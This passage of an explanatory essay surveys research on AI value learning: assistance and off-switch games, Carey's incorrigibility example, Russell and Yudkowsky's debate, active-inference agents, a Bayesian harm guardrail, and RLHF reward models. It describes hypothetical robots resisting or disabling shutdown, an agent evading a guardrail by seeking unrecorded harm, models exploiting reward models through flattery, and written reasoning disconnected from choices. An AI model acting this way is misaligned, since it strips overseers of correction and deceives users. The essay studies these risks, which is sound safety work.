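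Making the robot believe that it can't learn anything from people's behaviour would leave it with no reason to think that people would choose well after shutting it down. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence could resolve, the robot averages over it and acts as if it had a fixed goal, as Ramachandran and Amir's result about the average reward function implies.

None of this is harmful if the robot ends up with the right values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger of wrong values with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. Once the AI has asked people for their favourite colour, it has no more use for them.

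### Obedience and wrong priors

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a person and decides whether to follow each one. They proved that a robot that infers the person's preferences from her orders does at least as well as one that always obeys, provided its model is correct. It does better if she sometimes gives poor orders, but only by disobeying her. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best one.

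The results depended on which features the robot's model included. When the model lacked features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model had irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still learned the right preferences. Designers should therefore err towards including too many features. However, they can easily leave out one that matters, as with the old man's robot, which has no variable for whether a caller is really his daughter.

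Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. After each one, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone, and checks whether it would have followed the order if it had those preferences. A robot with a good model would nearly always have followed the order, so a robot that often finds it wouldn't have should keep obeying. In simulations, the test helped the robots that lacked features and did no harm to the others. But it depends on ignoring the prior, and they don't know of a similarly simple test for a fully Bayesian robot.

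Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed, including the robot's model. In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. The robot then takes the risky action whatever the human says, even if she orders it to shut down. The action is actually worth −50 in half of these cases, or 5% overall, which lowers her expected result by 2.5 points. Since she can never gain more than 2 points, no strategy gives her a positive expected result.

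Carey says a wrong prior could cause the same trouble. If the robot in the off-switch table gave zero probability to the action being bad, it would attribute every reach for the switch to the human's 5% error rate.

Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders raises the expected result in Carey's example to 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which nobody can press the button, the problem returns. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because even a robot with the correct reward function would then shut down and do nothing useful. Compensating the robot for whatever it loses by shutting down works only until it finds some small benefit in avoiding the button. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified part of the program, since a designer is unlikely to get the whole prior right. This seems sound, although his examples show that this part must also cover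 attempts to get around it.

### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, who helped develop both games, answered Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that finding a rule for learning human values is much easier than writing the values down, just as a square-root algorithm is easier to write than the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that this is progress but said it doesn't help with shutdown, because an AI with the wrong rule will still resist anyone who tries to correct it.

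Russell also says that an AI that is still uncertain will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. In the off-switch game, people might object to the AI resisting shutdown to keep observing, so it should ask about that too unless it is sure that resisting is harmless. The numbers above support him. If the robot saw a 2% chance that disabling its switch would leave people 50 points worse off, its plan to watch and then decide would be worth 4.9 points instead of 5.9, and it would defer.

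Russell adds that the paperclip example only works if the prior rules out everything people actually want. He argues that if the prior excludes their true values but includes a version only 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky replies that the AI will stop asking once further evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it isn't certain of anything. He expects its average estimate at that point to be far from human values under any rule anyone can currently state.

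Astral Codex Ten suggests that they disagree about whether an AI could end up with a model of human values that is wrong and can't be corrected. The habitual coffee drinker discussed earlier shows that it could, even without a bizarre prior, because a learner with an ordinary model became almost certain of something false about her. But that learner was wrong only about a drink, whereas Yudkowsky claims that the error would destroy everything people value.

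Russell's 99.9% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because two reward functions can agree about nearly everything that happens today and still differ completely on an outcome that only a very powerful agent could bring about. An agent that maximised the wrong one might have a strong reason to cause that outcome.

### Is an active inference agent more cautious?

Da Costa and colleagues argue that an agent which avoids risk and ambiguity will be cautious, so an assistant might begin by asking clarifying questions about a request.

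The claim about questions is plausible, since an agent that values information will ask even when the answer is unlikely to change its plan. But this motive weakens as the agent learns, as it does in the off-switch game. A reliable answer provides 0.67 nats of information when the chance that an action is good is 0.6, but only 0.06 nats when that chance is 0.99. The agent also values the same information equally whether it asks people or watches them, so curiosity gives it no particular reason to leave its off switch alone.

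Da Costa and colleagues' First Law agent would override explicit orders for a person's good. Because it counts surprise as harm, it could do so for trivial reasons. If a woman expects the robot to obey with probability 0.95, disobeying an order to shut down causes her 2.94 more nats of harm than obeying it. Getting coffee when she expected tea causes her 2.20 more nats than getting tea. If harm adds up from day to day, the robot would refuse to shut down if it foresaw that, in its absence, she would get coffee instead of tea on two mornings.

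Da Costa and colleagues conclude that people should limit such an agent's power to intervene until it understands what is good for people better than they do. The precaution is sensible, but it implies that the agent's own caution isn't enough to make it safe. Somebody would also have to judge when the agent had reached that understanding, and the agent might regard the limits as harmful.

### Can anyone solve these games at scale?

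Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals in a version of the video game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, using ten types of block (counting empty space). Only the human can see the plan. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake.

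A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually loses points by acting. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting by using a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a search algorithm to compare possible moves based on these predictions.

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated human. Noisily rational models predicted real players' actions badly and produced some of the worst assistants. The best model combined imitation of real players with planning. The next table compares assistants working with that model.

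| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts and copies what the human would do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants, without being told which was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. When AssistanceZero built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

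This is strong evidence that researchers can solve assistance games far larger than the early examples, and that an assistant uncertain about a goal can learn from corrections. It is much weaker evidence about shutdown, since the game has no off switch and the assistant has nothing to gain by resisting the player. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was about right, while Carey's objection concerns what happens when the prior is wrong.

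*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for games in which a single step can resolve all of the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that, over many rounds, a human and an assistant can learn to achieve an average reward of at least about 63% of what the best pair of policies would achieve. Cutting the remaining shortfall from that level tenfold takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if they agree on a code beforehand.

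A robot that serves several people faces another difficulty, because they may have reasons to mislead it. If it sets the heating to the average of two housemates' requests and one asks for 24°C, the other, who wants 20°C, can get it by asking for 16°C. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) explored how much less people would exaggerate if they had to demonstrate their preferences through choices that required them to give something up.

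### Using the posterior to bound harm

Another way to use uncertainty is to put it in a separate safety check, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to defer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories of the world, τ, given the data *D*. For an action in a given context, *x*, it picks the theory that is both plausible and pessimistic:

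$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

It then uses the probability of harm under that theory as its estimate. Suppose there are three theories.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The average chance of harm is about 2.8%, so a guardrail that used the average and blocked anything above 10% would let the action through. Bengio and colleagues' method picks theory B, estimates the chance of harm at 20% and blocks the action.

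Bengio and colleagues proved that, when the observations are independent and come from the same source, the estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true probability of harm and will stay that way. The guarantee holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't give the amount needed. In the example, if theory C were true, the real chance of harm would be 90%, far above the estimate. They also derived bounds for data that aren't independent. These bounds hold only with some probability, which is generally lower for tighter bounds.

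The true theory must also have a nonzero prior probability, an assumption that Carey criticised in assistance games. If the designer leaves that theory out, the remaining theories may all underestimate the harm. Four of the paper's authors, including Bengio, list an affiliation with LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to work on AI that is safe by design.

A working guardrail would also need reliable data about which outcomes are harmful, and Bengio and colleagues leave that to future work. They point out that an agent might tamper with the guardrail by seeking out situations where harm occurs but goes unrecorded. An agent that wanted to get an action past the guardrail would have a reason to do this.

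## Do today's language models learn values in this way?

Unlike the robots in the off-switch game and its relatives, today's chatbots are not designed to keep an explicit posterior over what people want. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Its developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

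One step of this recipe turns out to be Bayesian inference, but it isn't inference about people.

### Fine-tuning as inference about answers

If developers trained a language model only to earn reward, the ideal result would be a model that always gave the single highest-scoring answer. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[r(x)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big]$$

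Here *r*(*x*) is the reward for answer *x*, and β sets the size of the penalty. A large β weakens the effect of the rewards, which is the opposite of what β did under noisy rationality. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the best possible model has a familiar form:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

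The constant *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. Training brings the language model as close as it can to the posterior, so it is a form of variational inference, the type of approximation AVRIL uses.

Suppose the original model gives a curt answer with probability 0.7 and a polite one with probability 0.3, the curt answer has a reward of 0 and the polite one a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The curt answer keeps its weight of 0.7, while the polite one's weight becomes 0.3 × *e*² ≈ 2.22. Dividing by the total gives the polite answer a probability of about 0.76. The resulting model scores 0.54 on the training objective, compared with 0.40 for a model that is always polite and 0.30 for the original. With β = 2, the probability of the polite answer would rise only to 0.41, and with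 β = 0.1 it would exceed 0.999.

The best model in this example is still curt 24% of the time, although the reward model leaves no uncertainty that politeness is better. The heating controller that did not choose the option certain to succeed had a similar flaw, because it too was matching a distribution. Korbak and colleagues see matching a distribution as an advantage for text, since a model should be able to write more than one good poem. But it works poorly for answers that should never appear, because no finite penalty brings their probability to zero. For these cases, they describe a different target, which removes the forbidden answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

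The "evidence" here is an assumption that the model's answers are good according to the reward model, whereas in the café example it was a woman's walk. The inference is therefore about which answers to give, and any learning about human values has to happen earlier, when the developers fit the reward model. Korbak and colleagues take that step as given.

### What the reward model leaves out

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the probability that someone prefers answer *A* to answer *B* is

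$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

This is noisy rationality applied to a choice between two answers. Fitting a reward model is therefore similar to inverse reinforcement learning but simpler, and it relies on the same assumption about people. The main difference from the Bayesian version is that the usual reward model outputs a single number for each answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that this number doesn't show how uncertain it is. Training can then push the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates, such as long or flattering ones.

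A Bayesian reward model replaces the number with a distribution. Developers can approximate one by training several reward models and comparing their scores, or by treating only the network's last layer as uncertain, which gives a bell curve for each answer. They then have to decide how to turn the distribution back into a reward for training. Hahami and colleagues derive two formulas:

$$r_{\text{Bayes}} = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] \qquad\qquad r_{\text{cautious}} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

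The first comes from averaging Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading over the uncertain reward. The second assumes that an adversary may make the rewards worse than the distribution suggests, but is penalized for departing from it.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and the other two score it at −1. The average is 0.6. With β = 0.5, the Bayesian formula gives 0.89, so training would favour this disputed answer over one that all ten models scored at 0.7. The cautious formula gives −0.23, which ranks the disputed answer below one that all ten scored at 0. Uncertainty about the reward therefore makes training favour disputed answers more, unless the developers add caution separately. Ramachandran and Amir found a milder version of this problem, in which an agent that maximises expected reward ignores its uncertainty.

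Hahami and colleagues present theory and no new experiments, but they review earlier experiments in which cautious ways of combining reward models reduced this kind of exploitation. The protection is limited because reward models trained on similar data can share mistakes. If all ten score flattery too highly, their scores will be similar and the cautious formula will not penalise it. With only five reward models, the estimate of how much their scores differ is also very rough, with a typical error of about 71% in the variance.

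Disagreement among people is a different problem. Korbak and colleagues report that the people who compared answers agreed with one another 68% of the time in one well-known project and 72% in another. The Bradley–Terry rule treats such disagreement as noise. If half of a chatbot's users want short answers and half want long ones, a learner using this rule will make the same mistake as the one that fitted a single reward function to a café's tea and coffee lovers. Putting a posterior on the shared reward wouldn't help, because more comparisons would only make the learner more confident in that reward.

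A reward model could avoid this by inferring a separate reward for each person. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) moves in this direction by treating the reward as a latent variable and inferring a posterior over it from a few demonstrations that the user can supply after training. This is much closer to the value learning described in earlier sections, although the demonstrations still have to reflect what the user wants.

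### Learning a user's preferences during a conversation

A language model might also learn to infer preferences from the conversation, regardless of what its developers did with the reward model. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There were only 624 possible travellers with different tastes, so the researchers could build a "Bayesian Assistant" that computed the exact posterior.

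After five rounds, the Bayesian Assistant predicted 81% of the traveller's choices among new flights. The best of eight language models predicted 58%, and several did barely better than random guessing, which would get 33% right. Most hardly improved after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. People who took the assistant's role also fell well short of the Bayesian Assistant, improving from 39% to 47%.

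Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of three of the smaller models. One version learned to copy an assistant that always knew the right answer, and the other learned to copy the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters). The last two columns are for tasks it had not trained on.

| Assistant | Flights, after one round (%) | Flights, after five rounds (%) | Hotels (%) | Web shopping (%) |
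|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Bayesian Assistant itself | 58 | 81 | – | – |

Wrong guesses make better lessons than right answers, probably because the right answer in round two depends on tastes the traveller hasn't yet revealed, so a model can't learn how to work it out. The Bayesian Assistant, by contrast, bases its guess only on information the model has also seen. The improvement on web shopping is especially useful because shoppers' possible preferences are too varied for anyone to write down an exact Bayesian model.

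With 500 human travellers, the results were less clear. The original models did well from the first round, because most people want similar things, such as cheap flights, but they didn't improve. The fine-tuned models did improve, and the Bayesian-trained ones even beat the Bayesian Assistant. People's choices often contradicted their stated preferences, which makes an exact calculation that assumes consistent choices much less accurate. For learning values, the fine-tuned models' success is probably the most encouraging result in Qiu and colleagues' study, because the travellers broke the assumptions behind the training data.

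A model could pass these tests without representing anyone's preferences. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for such representations inside Qiu and colleagues' models. They fitted simple formulas that estimate the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs from a network's internal activity, and found that these beliefs became readable in the middle layers of both fine-tuned models. They then replaced part of that activity with a pattern typical of, for example, a traveller who likes low prices. The Bayesian-trained model's recommendations changed or stayed the same as they should have in 77% of cases, with the two kinds of case weighted equally. For the model trained on correct answers, the figure was 52%, close to chance.

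So the second model contained information about the traveller that it mostly didn't use. When the researchers calculated the best flight exactly from each model's beliefs, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose from 69% to 78% for the model trained on correct answers, but only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained one. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian-trained model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker, because it relies only partly on the beliefs they could read. Still, an engineer who can find and edit a model's estimate of what someone wants can check it in a way that someone who only observes behaviour can't.

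Other open models show a similar gap between inferring something and using it. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven of them, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a series of film ratings from one of four types of viewer. The larger models identified the viewer's type more accurately but did not reliably use this to predict how the viewer would rate a film outside the series. In a medical task, a patient who reported the "worst pain ever" might have been describing an emergency or exaggerating a minor complaint. Larger models recognised the patient's style better but still rated moderately urgent cases too close to the extremes. Samanta and colleagues also found that models judging a social dispute favoured the user more when they talked with the user than when they only read the same evidence.

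All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. For newer ones, the best evidence comes from *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which collected daily logs from 42 people over 28 to 44 days. Each person also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and *JARVIS-Bench* tested how well 54 language models could predict the answers. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

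| Information given to the model | Average accuracy of 54 models (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8 |
| Full record of behaviour | 47.2 |
| Full record and a personal profile | 50.7 |

The best model reached 55.0% from the behaviour record alone. When the researchers added a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 70.0%. Behaviour helps, and more than a description of the person does.

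These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of inference. A month of meals and errands may not show whether someone would prefer a quiet party, so even a perfect Bayesian learner might score well below 100%. About half of the events in each record were synthetic, written by a language model to contain indirect clues to the person's preferences. Removing them lowered the accuracy of predictions from behaviour by 2 to 11 points in the four models the researchers checked. The test also scores only the chosen option, so it doesn't measure whether a model is less confident when it is guessing.

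Inferring someone's preferences is also not enough for a model to determine when to act on them. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked ten models, not including the leading ones, to predict when a person would welcome help and why. No model's reasons matched the person's own more than 40% of the time. A model that did much better would still need to give weight to what it inferred, as the prisoner's dilemma experiments showed. If it infers that a user enjoys flattery, and its reward model overrates flattery, it will get better at flattering the user as its inference improves.

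### Language models as unusual active inference agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models already have most of what active inference requires. They learn a generative model by reducing prediction error, which corresponds to perception. They also act, because people publish their text, follow their plans and feed their output into other software. The missing part in 2023 was a fast way for a model to perceive the effects of its own actions.

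The theory helps explain why language models make things up. Someone whose only experience was overhearing conversations that switched every few minutes between years, places and speakers would have little context for any of them. If they heard a person draw a sword and shout about heretics, they would have to consider whether it came from medieval history, a fantasy novel or a video game. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict text with so little context will naturally treat fictional worlds much like the real one.

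"Predictive Minds: LLMs as Atypical Active Inference Agents" describes three ways in which the loop between action and perception could close. A model's text could end up on the web and in the next model's training data, developers could fine-tune later versions on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from people's responses. The paper predicts that tighter loops would make models more self-aware, much as someone watching dozens of security camera feeds could find themselves on the screens by waving. It also predicts that models would start changing the world to fit their predictions.

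Kulveit and colleagues didn't test these predictions, and the last one requires more than ordinary training. Ordinary training adjusts a model to predict the text it receives, but doesn't reward it for making that text easier to predict. A drive to change the world would have to come from somewhere else, such as reinforcement learning or developers repeatedly selecting models whose output had made later data more predictable. Such a drive would be a poor substitute for human values. Written text contains many scams, and a model that acted to make its expectations come true would write more of them. The agents that learned to seek holes on the frozen lake had the same problem, because they preferred whatever they had encountered most often.

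Training on human feedback changes this, because the developers' reward reshapes the distribution the model is trained to match. Korbak and colleagues mention active inference as one of several frameworks that describe desired behaviour as a distribution. The posterior in their formula plays much the same role as a preference prior, except that it is a distribution over the model's answers rather than over what happens in the world afterwards.

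### Two proposals to join them

Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, proposes going further by replacing reward with active inference. Wen argues that agents that learn from their own experience will still need people to write and repair reward functions for every new task, and that this will become the main obstacle to progress. In Wen's design, a language model supplies the world model and suggests plans, and the agent uses expected free energy to choose between them.

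Wen illustrates this with a laboratory assistant running an enzyme test when an indicator turns yellow. Its free energy rises from 0.5 to 3.2, and it becomes 94% sure that the mixture is acidic. It then scores three plans: measuring the acidity and correcting it slowly (0.2), asking a human (0.4), and adding base at once (0.6). It chooses the first, which has the lowest score.

The example is a story with made-up numbers, and Wen describes the paper as conceptual. It also assumes that somebody has put a preference for avoiding spills in the agent's preference prior. Exponentiating a reward function turns it into such a prior, so designers still have to anticipate hazards and may forget one. A reward-maximising assistant with the same knowledge and a penalty for spills could choose the same plan. Active inference adds a motive to measure first, which is useful here but doesn't specify what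 the agent should protect.

The companion proposal, *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025), explains how the preferences might enter. It writes the four arrays of a discrete active inference model as sentences. A preference might be to find the simplest solution that passes every test, and a belief might be that rotating a pattern preserves its structure. Many agents work in a hierarchy with human values at the top, and each agent passes preferences down to those below it. People could then read and edit an agent's beliefs separately from its preferences.

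This separation is attractive because mixing up beliefs and preferences caused much of the trouble with the woman who expected pain. However, the sentences would help only if they controlled the agent's behaviour. Tsvilodub and colleagues' second model shows that a network can hold information about a user without using it, and written statements could likewise have no effect on what a model does. Wen acknowledges that natural language may not make a system transparent. Another planned safeguard is for the agent to reason through two versions of the free energy formula until the results agree. Since the two versions are mathematically equal, comparing them would catch a slip in the reasoning but not a false belief or a bad preference.

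Wen has not built the combined system in either paper, though parts of it exist separately. Language models can write plans and describe beliefs, and AXIOM learned arcade games with an active inference model, though it received its reward as an input. Wen's second paper proposes tests on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, with added measures of how well agents respond to correction, how far they drift from their original constraints and how human their written reasoning looks. The first two measures would be informative, but an agent could do well on the third by writing sensible explanations that had no effect on its choices.
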